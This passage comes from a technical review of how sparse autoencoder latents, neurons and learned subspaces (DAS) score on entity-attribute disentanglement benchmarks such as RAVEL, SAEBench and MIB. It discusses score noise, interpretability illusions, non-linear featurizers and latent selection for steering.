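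| Model and variable | SAE latents | MFA | Neurons | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, continent | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma-2, country | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma-2, language | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma-2, MCQA position | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1, continent | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3.1, country | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama-3.1, language | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
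| Llama-3.1, MCQA position | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

MFA beat latents in all eight rows and beat neurons in five of the six RAVEL rows. It also did slightly better than DAS on the continent attribute. But the comparison is uneven, because Shafran and colleagues trained MFA on the benchmark's own training prompts, while Gemma Scope and Llama Scope provide general-purpose SAEs. Shafran and colleagues also report scores on the validation set, which other researchers use to tune their methods. Training an SAE on the same prompts would show how much of the improvement comes from the regions rather than the data.

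The regions do matter for cities. When Shafran and colleagues let the mask select only the centres in Gemma-2, the scores stayed at 86% for continent, 64% for language and 59% for country. This may be because the hidden vectors of cities on the same continent lie close together. On MCQA, the same restriction cut the score from 80% to 39%, so the position of the right answer depends on variation within regions.

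*Programmable Semantic Interventions* keeps the learned linear subspace of DAS but reduces the supervision. The experimenter lists the possible answers and a rule for how they should change, instead of running a program to get the intended answer. The training target is the probability that the unpatched language model gives to each listed answer. On the position and the label, this method roughly matched or beat the published DAS scores, but part of the advantage came from more training data and more updates. With equal data and training, the two methods scored about the same. On RAVEL, the new method scored lower than DAS for every variable, which the paper attributes to the model spreading its probability over many possible answers. It still beat the other published methods, including masks over latents, in all but one case.

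## How well does SAEBench's version tell one sparse autoencoder from another?

SAEBench, by Karvonen and colleagues, includes RAVEL among its eight tests to help SAE designers judge whether a new design is better than an old one. Most scores that later papers report for standard SAEs on this test lie between about 0.70 and 0.76, so a small measurement error can change the ranking.

### How SAEBench runs the test

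Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M, a much smaller model. They trained every SAE on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, so that differences in score would come from the design and not the data. Chanin (2026), a co-author of SAEBench, notes in the audit *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that the RAVEL code has datasets only for Gemma-2-2B.

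The test uses two of the original five entity types, with three attributes each: country, continent and language for cities, and country of birth, field and gender for Nobel laureates. Karvonen and colleagues keep the 500 entities and 90 templates on which the model is most accurate. Each SAE then goes through these steps:

1. The SAE encodes the hidden vectors at the last token of the base and source names.
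2. A multi-task mask learns which latents to swap for a given attribute. It trains for two passes over 7,000 examples, half of which reward a change in the target attribute and half of which reward leaving the other attributes alone. The temperature falls from 1 to 0.0001.
3. The experimenter applies the mask to 3,000 other examples and averages the Cause and Isolation scores.

Karvonen and colleagues describe the test examples as separate from the training examples, but they don't mention splitting them by entity or template. The original benchmark had one setting for testing generalisation to new entities and another for new templates.

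SAEBench does not add the reconstruction error back after patching. With $f_b$ and $f_s$ for the latent activations in the base and source runs and $m$ for the mask, the patched vector is simply

$$\hat h = W_D\big((1-m)\odot f_b + m\odot f_s\big) + b_D .$$

When Karvonen and colleagues added the error back, as they do in some of their other tests, the Cause score fell and the Disentangle score often dropped by about 0.02. This is probably because the error from the base run still contains some information about the base entity, which counteracts the change. But without the error, the score depends on reconstruction as well as separation, as in Chaudhary and Geiger's test.

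SAEBench's charts include a PCA baseline, which treats the principal components as latents, but Karvonen and colleagues describe no masked-neuron baseline for RAVEL. The benchmark therefore can't show whether any of its SAEs outperforms the neurons. To set an upper reference point, Karvonen and colleagues jointly trained a rotation and a mask using the multi-task loss, for ten passes instead of two. This combination of MDAS and MDBM scored 0.87.

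The bottom of the scale is less clear, because SAEBench lists no score for doing nothing or for swapping the whole vector. Either intervention would score 0.7 if the base and source entities shared the relevant value in 40% of pairs. That much overlap is plausible for laureates, most of whom are men, unless the code chooses pairs that differ.

### Sparsity, width and architecture

L0, the usual measure of an SAE's sparsity, is the average number of latents active on a token. The SAEs in the suite have target L0 values from 20 to 640. Karvonen and colleagues found that RAVEL scores generally rise with L0 and are best at values above 400, well beyond the 20 to 200 that researchers typically use. They call this preference for high L0 unexpected, and suggest that a very sparse SAE has to pack several concepts into each of its few active latents, which makes the concepts harder to change separately.

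Better reconstruction could also produce this trend. An SAE with more active latents reconstructs the vector more accurately, which raises its RAVEL score in SAEBench because SAEBench leaves out the reconstruction error. Comparing the trend with and without the error term would help distinguish these explanations.

Among the seven designs, the Matryoshka SAE did best on RAVEL when the dictionary had about 65,000 latents and L0 was between 40 and 200. A Matryoshka SAE has nested dictionaries and is trained to reconstruct the vector from the first few thousand latents alone, from a larger set that includes them, and from the whole dictionary. This encourages the early latents to learn broad concepts and leaves finer distinctions to the later ones. Karvonen and colleagues found that the Matryoshka SAE's advantage often disappeared above an L0 of 200, and that it may shrink or vanish in smaller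 dictionaries. The standard ReLU SAE did worst of the seven.

Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (October 2026) give exact numbers for two of these designs in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*. They trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with only 50 million tokens. They first whitened the hidden vectors, which makes every direction vary equally and leaves no two coordinates correlated. One of the designs, BatchTopK, keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens, so the number of active latents can vary from token to token. The table gives the Disentangle scores, with the standard deviation over five training runs (three for BeFOND, a new method).

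| Latents | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | Mean-field | BeFOND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.729 ± 0.005 | 0.731 ± 0.003 | 0.696 ± 0.003 | 0.786 ± 0.002 |
| 65,536 | 0.745 ± 0.005 | 0.737 ± 0.004 | 0.733 ± 0.003 | 0.814 ± 0.000 |
| 131,072 | 0.751 ± 0.003 | 0.739 ± 0.002 | 0.734 ± 0.005 | 0.816 ± 0.001 |
| 524,288 | 0.748 ± 0.004 | 0.743 ± 0.003 | 0.685 ± 0.029 | 0.827 ± 0.001 |

For BatchTopK and Matryoshka, these scores are from the better of two sparsity settings. The two designs' lowest scores, about 0.72, came from the smallest dictionaries at the sparser setting. Doubling the Matryoshka SAE's target L0 from 200 to 400 raised its score by 0.013 with 16,384 latents and by 0.009 with 524,288, but made no difference with 131,072. This agrees with the trend in SAEBench, but the effect is small.

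The effect of width is less consistent between the two papers. Karvonen and colleagues report that, across their disentanglement tests as a group, most designs got worse as the dictionary grew, while Matryoshka improved. In the table, BatchTopK gained 0.022 between 16,384 and 131,072 latents, more than Matryoshka did. Sparsity may explain the difference, since a larger dictionary might hurt a very sparse SAE but help a denser one. Karvonen and colleagues averaged over L0 values from 40 to 200, whereas the BatchTopK scores in the table come from target L0 values of 400 to 800.

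The same difference could explain why Matryoshka loses its lead. Vafaii and colleagues' BatchTopK SAEs tied with Matryoshka at the smallest dictionary size and scored slightly higher at the other three. Karvonen and colleagues also found little advantage for Matryoshka at those L0 values. Comparing the two designs at an L0 of 100 could therefore give a different winner than comparing them at 600.

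More training data doesn't seem to change the score much. A Gemma Scope SAE with 524,288 latents, trained on 8 billion tokens, scored 0.756, while a BatchTopK SAE of the same width, trained on 160 times less data, scored 0.748. The two also differ in design and in whether the vectors were whitened, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data.

### A method without an encoder

BeFOND, which Vafaii and colleagues propose, gives the largest improvement in the table. It has a dictionary of directions but no encoder. For each hidden vector, it starts with a probability that each latent is active and refines these probabilities over ten rounds.

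In each round, latents with similar directions suppress one another. Suppose the France and Belgium latents have overlapping directions, and the vector for Paris initially gives both some support. As the France latent accounts for more of the vector, less is left for the Belgium latent to explain, so the Belgium latent's probability falls. A standard encoder computes each latent from a single weighted sum of the hidden vector's coordinates. Vafaii and colleagues prove that no function of one such sum can give the exact probability when directions overlap, at least in the simple statistical model they assume.

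With 524,288 latents, BeFOND scored 0.079 higher than BatchTopK. It did better on both halves of the score, with a Cause of 0.800 against 0.719 and an Isolation of 0.854 against 0.776. If we take SAEBench's 0.87 as the ceiling, BeFOND closed about two-thirds of the gap between BatchTopK and that ceiling.

Refining the latents over several rounds can't fully explain BeFOND's score, because the mean-field baseline in the table also refines them, for 20 rounds, and it scored below BatchTopK at every width. The baseline learns its dictionary with the standard Adam algorithm, while BeFOND uses an update rule intended to learn rare features as fast as common ones. Differences in sparsity could also affect the comparison. The score tends to rise with L0, and Vafaii and colleagues' results table gives a target L0 for the BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs but no L0 for BeFOND.

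### Repeating the test on one SAE

A ranking is only useful if the same SAE gets about the same score each time. Chanin ran the test five times, with different random seeds, on two Gemma Scope SAEs from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of each score.

| Score | 65k latents | 16k latents |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | 0.676 ± 0.019 | 0.655 ± 0.008 |
| Isolation | 0.736 ± 0.018 | 0.736 ± 0.011 |
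| Disentangle | 0.706 ± 0.001 | 0.696 ± 0.003 |

An appendix to the audit mixes up the names of the Isolation and Disentangle scores, but the numbers fit the usual definition, since 0.706 is the average of 0.676 and 0.736.

For the larger SAE, the Disentangle score varies far less than either of the scores it averages. Averaging always removes some noise, but not this much. If $\sigma_C$ and $\sigma_I$ are the standard deviations of Cause and Isolation, and $\rho$ is the correlation between them, the standard deviation of their average is

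$$\sigma_D = \tfrac12\sqrt{\sigma_C^2+\sigma_I^2+2\rho\,\sigma_C\sigma_I}.$$

If the two scores varied independently, $\rho$ would be zero and $\sigma_D$ would be 0.013. The observed $\sigma_D$ is 0.001, which requires $\rho$ to be almost exactly −1. For the smaller SAE, the same calculation gives a $\rho$ of about −0.85.

So when Cause goes up from one run to the next, Isolation goes down by nearly the same amount. We would expect this if the seed affects how many latents the mask selects. Suppose one run's mask selects many latents, with a Cause of 0.70 and an Isolation of 0.71, and another run's mask selects fewer, with 0.65 and 0.76. Both have a Disentangle score of 0.705. The mask's training loss weights the two goals equally, so it does little to favor either outcome.

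A steady average therefore shows that the test gives about the same trade-off each time, but not that the mask selects the same latents. A method that separated nothing could score about 0.5 just as steadily.

Chanin also works out how large a difference between two SAEs has to be before one run of each can establish it. The difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$ times that of a single run. Since five runs give only a rough estimate $s$ of the latter, Chanin uses a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, and the threshold at the 95% level is

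$$|\Delta|^* = 2.776\,\sqrt2\,s \approx 3.93\,s .$$

This gives the larger SAE a threshold of 0.004 for its Disentangle score and 0.075 for its Cause score. The noise in the smaller SAE's Disentangle score is about three times as large, so its threshold would be 0.012. The two SAEs' Disentangle scores differ by less than that, 0.010, so a single run of each might not be enough to rank them.

The Cause and Isolation scores are too noisy to rank similar SAEs, and Chanin advises against using them for this. They are still precise enough to show whether a method changes everything or nothing, since noise of 0.02 hardly matters when the two scores are 0.95 and 0.50.

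### Telling similar SAEs apart

An SAE retrained from a different random start will have different latents and may get a different score. Repeating the test on a finished SAE doesn't measure this variation. In Vafaii and colleagues' experiments, the Disentangle scores of BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs had standard deviations of 0.002 to 0.009 over five training runs. The difference between the two at 16,384 latents (0.729 against 0.731) is within this range, while the difference of 0.012 at 131,072 latents is above it.

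Chanin tested this more systematically with two groups of SAEs. The first group was BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs with 50 or 100 active latents, each trained once on 1.5 billion tokens. Chanin compared the spread of the four designs' average scores with the fluctuation in each SAE's score between checkpoints, after removing the overall trend. For the Disentangle score, the spread was 2.6 times the fluctuation, which Chanin considers comfortably stable. The ratio was 1.0 for Cause and 0.7 for Isolation. The Disentangle score also rose steadily during training, as a measure of quality should.

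The other group is closer to what designers usually compare. Its four Matryoshka SAEs differ only in how many nested dictionaries are sampled at each training step, from one to four. Chanin trained each variant three times on 300 million tokens and scored nine checkpoints of every run. This gives 108 values for each score, and their variance can be divided into three parts.

| Score | Between variants | Between training runs | Between checkpoints |
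|---|---|---|---|
| Disentangle | 25% | 26% | 49% |
| Isolation | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| Cause | 2% | 17% | 81% |

In simulations with pure noise, fewer than one in a thousand trials produced a share between variants above 20%. Only seven of the 34 scores that Chanin examined passed this threshold. The seven were RAVEL's Disentangle score, four measures of reconstruction, and two settings of a test that trains classifiers on latents.

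The simulation may make this result look stronger for RAVEL than it is, because it assumes that all 108 values are independent, with no lasting differences between training runs of the same variant. The Disentangle score clearly did have such differences. With three runs per variant, they alone would produce a share between variants of about 26% ÷ 3, or 9%. The observed share is 2.9 times that. In a standard analysis of variance, which compares the averages of the twelve runs, the ratio must be about 4.1 to be significant at the 5% level. By this stricter test, the evidence that RAVEL can distinguish these four variants is only suggestive.

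The rankings were not stable either. When Chanin ranked the four variants separately for each set of training runs, the average correlation between the rankings was only +0.20, where +1 would be perfect agreement. Two different variants came first across the three sets. A designer who trained each variant once and picked the one with the best RAVEL score could easily have picked a different one after retraining.

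Chanin acknowledges that three training runs are too few for precise estimates. The four variants may also be about equally good, in which case no test should rank them consistently. Still, the experiment shows that a difference of several thousandths between two similar SAEs, each trained once, is poor evidence for a design choice. The gap of 0.079 between BeFOND and BatchTopK is much larger.

### Scrambled SAEs and random features

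One way to check whether a repeatable score also measures what it is supposed to is to test SAEs that are certainly bad. Chanin took the smaller Gemma Scope SAE, which scored 0.697 in this experiment, and damaged it in two ways. The first version keeps the encoder but shuffles the decoder, so each latent adds another latent's direction to the vector. The second has random weights, with a threshold that keeps the number of active latents about the same. The first scored 0.290 and the second 0.291.

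RAVEL clearly detects this kind of damage. But both scores are far below 0.5, which an SAE could reach by copying the vector well without separating any attributes. They can fall this low because SAEBench leaves out the reconstruction error. A scrambled decoder destroys most of the model's information about the entity, so the answers are wrong whether or not the attribute was supposed to change. The remaining 29% may be answers that the model can predict from the prompt alone, such as a laureate's gender.

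About half of the gap between 0.29 and 0.70 could therefore come from reconstruction. An SAE that passes this check preserves useful information about entities, but its latents may not match the model's attributes.

A harder test would use an SAE whose directions are random but which still reconstructs the vectors fairly well. *Sanity checks for sparse autoencoders*, by Korznikov and colleagues (2026), compares trained SAEs with baselines built from random features. According to Chanin's summary, these baselines match the trained SAEs on causal editing, among other tests. This is consistent with the collapse to 0.29, because an SAE can contain random features without all its weights being random. If the baselines do match on causal editing, an SAE could score well without having learned the right directions, and Chanin's scrambled versions can't rule that out for RAVEL.

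The most direct check would be whether better SAEs get higher scores when the right answer is known. Chanin did this for three other SAEBench tests, using synthetic vectors built from known directions. RAVEL can't be checked this way because it needs a real language model to answer questions about the patched entity, and nobody has a list of the true directions in a real model.

Vafaii and colleagues' results provide a little indirect evidence. BeFOND had the highest RAVEL scores and also recovered known directions best on synthetic data. The average similarity between its directions and the true ones was 0.90, compared with 0.81 for BatchTopK and 0.84 for Matryoshka after adjustments to prevent inactive latents. But BatchTopK scored slightly higher than Matryoshka on RAVEL in most dictionaries, the reverse of their order on the synthetic data.

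### Comparing a score of 0.7 with other implementations

Four implementations have tested SAE latents on entity attributes. Each reports a score, from 0 to 1 or as a percentage, that combines success at changing one attribute with success at preserving others, but they differ in nearly everything that affects this score.

| Implementation | Language model | Attributes | Selection of latents | Reconstruction error |
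|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Llama2-7B | 23, for five entity types | classifier | left out |
| Chaudhary and Geiger | GPT-2 small | 2, for cities | mask | left out |
| SAEBench | Gemma-2-2B | 6, for cities and laureates | mask | left out |
| MIB | Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B | 3, for cities | mask | added back |

An average of 0.7 would have beaten every method in the original benchmark, including MDAS. In Chaudhary and Geiger's test, one would expect about the same score from masks that swapped nearly everything or nearly nothing. In SAEBench, 0.7 is an ordinary result for a public SAE.

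Scores from SAEBench and MIB aren't comparable, even for the same language model and the same collection of SAEs. On Gemma-2, Gemma Scope latents average 62% at their best layers on MIB's three city attributes, about 8 points less than Chanin's two SAEs scored in SAEBench. Learned subspaces also score lower in MIB, where DAS averages 74%, compared with 87% for SAEBench's combined method. Since both kinds of featurizer do better in SAEBench, at least part of the difference probably comes from the test rather than the latents. Unlike MIB, SAEBench includes laureates and leaves out the reconstruction error, and it trains its masks with different settings.

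Software can also affect the result. Chanin had to patch SAEBench's RAVEL code because it fails with a recent version of a standard library for running language models. To check the whole pipeline, Chanin compared several scores with those SAEBench's developers had published and found close agreement, but the comparison did not include any RAVEL scores.

Judging whether 0.7 is a good score therefore requires other scores from the same run of the same code. SAEBench provides one for learned subspaces, but not for a mask over Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 raw coordinates at layer 12, trained and tested on the same examples. That second score is needed to tell whether latents improve on neurons.

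## Is a learned subspace a fair standard?

DAS outscored latents in nearly every test described so far. How much this counts against latents depends on whether a subspace trained with DAS is a fair comparison.

### Training on the task

We should expect DAS to outscore a general-purpose SAE, because DAS trains on the same kind of interventions that the benchmark scores, while the SAE learns its directions before anyone has chosen an attribute to look for.

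Chaudhary and Geiger use DAS as a skyline to show what linear features could achieve, not as an equal competitor to SAEs. They argue that an SAE whose latents spanned the same subspaces could do equally well.

Suppose $w$ is one of the directions that DAS found. An SAE could have one latent with direction $w$ and activation $\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot h)$, and another with direction $-w$ and activation $\mathrm{ReLU}(-w\cdot h)$. Swapping both changes the vector by $(w\cdot h_s - w\cdot h_b)\,w$, which is the DAS patch along $w$. So two latents per direction are enough to match DAS, as long as the SAE also reconstructs the rest of the vector.

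But one latent of each pair is active on almost every input, so copying a subspace of $k$ dimensions this way takes about $k$ active latents. Huang and colleagues report that MDAS scores well with a subspace of only 4% of the vector's dimensions. In Llama2-7B that is about 160 dimensions, so copying the subspace would take about 160 active latents for a single attribute, while researchers typically aim for 20 to 200 in total. An SAE with a latent for each country would need far fewer, but a high DAS score doesn't guarantee that such an SAE exists. Sparse latents may not be able to reach the DAS score, because it is a target for linear directions in general.

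Neurons are a fairer comparison than a learned subspace because, like latents, they aren't trained on attribute labels. Chaudhary and Geiger, and later Mueller and colleagues, trained the same kind of mask on both neurons and latents. The labels help latents slightly more, because an SAE has more latents than the vector has neurons, so its mask has more switches to adjust. Supervision explains part of the gap between latents and DAS, but it can't explain why latents fail to beat neurons.

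Labels also don't seem essential for approaching DAS's performance. The mixture of factor analyzers learns its directions without labels, and it matched DAS on the continent attribute, although it trained on the benchmark's own prompts.

### Patching through a direction the model doesn't use

A patch can produce the right answer without showing where the model keeps the information. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. They illustrate it with a small network that has one input $x$, three hidden neurons and one output $y$:

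$$h = (x,\,0,\,x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 .$$

The output always equals the input. Neuron 1 copies the input but has no effect on the output. Neuron 2 could affect the output, but it is zero on every input. Only neuron 3 passes the input to the output. The table shows what happens when the base input is 1 and the source input is 5.

| Patched direction | Hidden vector | Output |
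|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| neuron 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| neuron 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| neuron 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the base vector's coordinate along the patched direction is $1/\sqrt2$ and the source vector's is $5/\sqrt2$. The patch multiplies the direction by the difference, $4/\sqrt2$, and adds the result, $(2,2,0)$, to the base vector. Because the two inputs differ in neuron 1, the patch also changes neuron 2, giving it a value that no input produces. The output is then $2\cdot 2 + 1 = 5$. This works for any pair of inputs, even though patching neuron 1 or neuron 2 alone does not change the output.

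Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, where the model has to pick the right one of two names. They used DAS to find a single direction for the order in which the two names first appear, once in the residual stream after layer 8 and once inside that layer's MLP. The MLP expands the vector from 768 numbers to 3,072, then multiplies by a matrix to get back to 768, so at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions have no effect on its output. Earlier work had found that this MLP contributes little to the task.

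The percentages below show how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. At 100% the preference is gone, and above 100% the model prefers the other name on average.

| Patch | Inside the MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| learned direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| whole vector | −8% | 123.6% |

Every direction in the residual stream affects some later component, so "ignored" there means ignored by the three attention heads that mainly determine which name the model outputs. Removing the ignored part made little difference to the effect in the residual stream, but it removed most of the effect inside the MLP. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They saw the same pattern with facts in GPT-2 XL, where patching a direction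 inside an MLP could make the model output Rome as the Eiffel Tower's location.

Several of the researchers who developed DAS disagree with this interpretation. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the small network can also be described as computing $x - x + x$. The direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ contributes $x$ to the output, $(1,-1,0)/\sqrt2$ contributes $-x$, and neuron 3 contributes another $x$. The patch changes the first term, which gives $5 - 1 + 1 = 5$. On this account, the patch acts on a real signal that another signal normally cancels.

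Makelov and colleagues accept that the choice between the two descriptions is arbitrary in the small network, because rotating the hidden layer swaps the roles of the directions. But they think cancellation is unlikely in real models. By their argument, nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components would contain such a pair of signals, whatever its weights.

Wu and colleagues also argue that removing the part of a direction that doesn't affect the output is a bad test, because even neuron 3 fails it. The direction of neuron 3 is the sum of $(0,\,0.4,\,0.2)$, which affects the output, and $(0,\,-0.4,\,0.8)$, which doesn't. When they patch along the first part alone, the output is 1.8 instead of 5.

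This calculation leaves the first part at its reduced length, but the patching formula is meant for directions of length 1. Rescaling it to length 1 gives the hidden vector $(1,\,1.6,\,1.8)$ and an output of 5, so neuron 3 passes. The rescaling removes the discrepancy in this example, although Wu and colleagues, who mention that the original code does rescale, claim that this makes the discrepancy larger. The supposedly illusory direction then passes too, because a single output depends on only one direction. We therefore can't use the small network to tell whether the test works.

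Their more general point is more convincing. Natural inputs also vary along directions that later layers ignore, so a direction can include some of that variation and still be faithful to the model. They also doubt the evidence from GPT-2 small, where the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the residual-stream direction. They count 4.2% as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a signal, so a component that moves the model's preference halfway still matters.

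Either way, the dispute matters less for the tests of entity attributes, which mostly patch the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues recommend patching there because everything that earlier layers pass on at a token goes through its residual stream vector. This doesn't fully prevent the problem, since attention may already have copied information about the city to later tokens. Wu and colleagues note that ordinary patches of neurons can have the same effect, but DAS has more chances to find a direction of this kind because it searches all directions for whatever changes the answer.

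RAVEL's isolation requirement rules out a patch that changes the country by bringing in everything about Tokyo, but not one that works through a normally inactive direction, if that direction affects only the country. Testing on unseen entities rules out a subspace that works only for the training cities, but the illusory direction in the small network works for every input. Makelov and colleagues also tested their GPT-2 small directions on new names and sentence templates, and the MLP direction still had its effect. A high MDAS score on unseen cities is therefore good evidence that an experimenter can change the country separately at that point in the model, but weaker evidence that the model itself uses this subspace to represent the country.

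### Maps flexible enough to fit any program

DAS can only rotate the hidden vector. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* examines what happens without this restriction, and proves that a suitable map can then make any network match any program for its task. The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
- Different inputs always produce different hidden vectors, at every layer.
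- At every layer, each possible answer has at least one hidden vector that leads to it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the steps of the program.
- The network solves the task.

An invertible map matches the program only if it turns the hidden vectors into coordinates in which every interchange intervention gives the program's answer. The theorem covers interventions that use values from actual inputs, as the tests here do.

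Roughly, this is possible because the map itself can encode which city is in which country. Since the vector for Paris is unique, the map can assign it a coordinate for "France", whether or not the model represents the country separately. After the swap, the inverse map can return whichever vector makes the model output "Japan".

The theorem doesn't guarantee that training can find such a map, but experiments show that it sometimes can. The paper trained invertible neural networks as maps for the task with the two names, on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The maps reached near-perfect accuracy even on models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. These models violate the fifth assumption, so the problem extends beyond the cases the theorem covers. With a linear map, accuracy on the largest model came close to perfect only once the model was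 fully trained.

Flexible maps don't always succeed. In a simpler task with a small network, accuracy stayed around 50% for a program that just copies the first part of the input. The paper attributes this to a map with too little capacity.

A high score from a non-linear featurizer is therefore weak evidence unless the experimenter also runs controls. Arad and colleagues cite this result when they warn about the non-linear entry to the 2025 shared task. But the extra network probably doesn't explain that entry's lead over DAS on RAVEL, since the team's simpler variant did about as well. One useful control would be to train the same featurizer on a model with random weights. Another is to test the featurizer on entities it wasn't trained on. In the task with the two names, the learned maps had low accuracy on names that were absent from training.

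SAEs are also non-linear, but this result gives little reason to distrust them, because their map is fixed before anyone chooses an attribute. The labels affect only which latents the experimenter swaps. DAS, by contrast, fits its map to the task, and the restriction to linear maps prevents it from matching everything. But this restriction is appropriate only if the model represents the attribute linearly. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that they can learn part of the task themselves.

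### Seen and unseen entities

Testing a learned subspace on new entities is a good way to check whether DAS has found something general. The DAS scores of about 95 on GPT-2 small lack this check, because the same 40 cities appear in training and in the final test. Training used 1,120 interventions per target, so each city was the base about 28 times and the source about 28 times.

This makes memorisation possible. If each city has its own hidden vector, 40 vectors in 768 dimensions are few enough that some direction will almost certainly fit any set of labels. DAS could in principle combine such an accidental direction with one that changes the model's answer, much as in the three-neuron network. A mask over neurons is far less able to do this because it can only switch existing coordinates on or off. In experiments on GPT-2 small, Makelov and colleagues found that overfitting was a real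 concern when they trained DAS on few names.

On RAVEL's unseen entities, MDAS scored 60.1, about 35 points below DAS on GPT-2 small. Most of this gap could have causes other than the entities being new. The RAVEL average includes verbs, on which MDAS almost completely failed. For country and continent alone, MDAS averaged about 77 on unseen cities, and there it had to preserve five other attributes instead of one. The language models also differ, and doing nothing probably scores much higher in the GPT-2 small test than in RAVEL.

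A comparison within Llama2-7B is more informative. MDAS scored 65.6 on familiar entities with unseen templates, and 60.1 on unseen entities with familiar templates. Assuming that unseen templates don't make the test easier, unseen entities lower its score by at least 5.5 points compared with a test where entities and templates are both familiar. Scores for multi-task neuron masks differ by only 0.2 points between the same two tests, so MDAS leads them by 11.7 points when the templates are unseen but by only 6.4 when the entities are.

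Testing on familiar entities can therefore exaggerate the advantage of learned subspaces over neurons. But some of the advantage remains on unseen entities, so memorisation can't fully explain it. Learned subspaces are still a useful standard for SAEs, preferably with scores from unseen entities.

The size of the exaggeration is unknown for GPT-2 small. Huang and colleagues found that subspaces for country from the early layers of Llama2-7B failed on new cities, and the best DAS scores on GPT-2 small also come from its early layers. Chaudhary and Geiger's test could not have detected such a failure. Retraining DAS with 10 of the 40 cities held out would show whether its subspaces also work for cities it did not train on.

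## Why do latents fall short?

Supervision helps explain why latents score lower than DAS, but not why they so often fail to beat neurons. The cause could be the SAE's reconstruction, the choice of latents, how the SAE divides concepts among its latents, or the language model itself. More than one of these could contribute, but they would produce different patterns of scores.

### Information lost in reconstruction

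A mask over latents can't transfer information that the SAE fails to reconstruct. SAEBench discards the reconstruction error, so it also loses facts about the base city. MIB adds the error back, which can leave traces of the attribute's old value.

Adding the reconstruction error back doesn't close the gap, which suggests that reconstruction isn't the main problem. With the error added back, latents in MIB still scored lower than DAS on all three city attributes and mostly lower than neurons. In SAEBench, adding it back often lowered the Disentangle score slightly. The best SAE in Chaudhary and Geiger's test preserved 95% of GPT-2 small's answers at layer 1 and still only tied with neurons.

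Reconstruction error could still explain part of the latents' low score, because neither version of the test transfers the source city's error. An experimenter could measure the loss by training DAS and a neuron mask on the reconstructed vectors $\hat h_b$ and $\hat h_s$ instead of the originals. A much lower DAS score would mean that the SAE had lost information that matters. If DAS still did well, the information would have survived, and the latents' low score would need another explanation.

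### Latents that detect an attribute without controlling it

An SAE might have latents that control the country attribute while the experimenter picks others that only respond to it. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) studied this difference in steering, where an experimenter raises a latent's activation to make the model write about a concept.

They gave each latent two scores, both based on the 20 tokens that its direction would promote most if it went straight to the model's output. The input score looks at the tokens that activate the latent most strongly, and is the share of them that are among those 20. For the output score, they raised the latent's activation while the model processed the neutral prompt "In my experience,". If $p$ and $r$ are the probability and rank of the best-placed of the 20 tokens, and $V$ is the size of the vocabulary, the output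 score is the increase in

$$P=\Big(1-\frac{r}{V}\Big)\,p .$$

In a sample of 100 latents from every layer of Gemma-2 2B and 9B, few had both a high input score and a high output score. Input scores were high in the early layers, output scores were high in the last third, and both were low in the middle layers. For example, a latent in layer 8 that fires on the word "primary" has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of nearly zero, and amplifying the latent a lot made the model repeat "school". A latent in layer 22 for "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying the latent moderately produced a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

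When Arad, Mueller and Belinkov kept only latents with output scores of at least 0.9, the average number of promoted tokens in the steered text rose from about 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. Random subsets of the same size gave no improvement. This test is somewhat circular, since the output score and the measure of success both count the same 20 tokens. Their results on AxBench, a benchmark where another language model rates the steered text, are more independent. The scores below are for Gemma-2 9B.

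| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, new run without filtering | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 (weakly supervised) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The nearly threefold improvement the paper describes is relative to the original AxBench result. Filtering multiplied the new unfiltered run's score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31.

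*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) finds that a latent with a stronger statistical link to a task does not necessarily have a larger effect when an experimenter intervenes on it. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that picking the latents with the highest statistical scores is suboptimal for steering.

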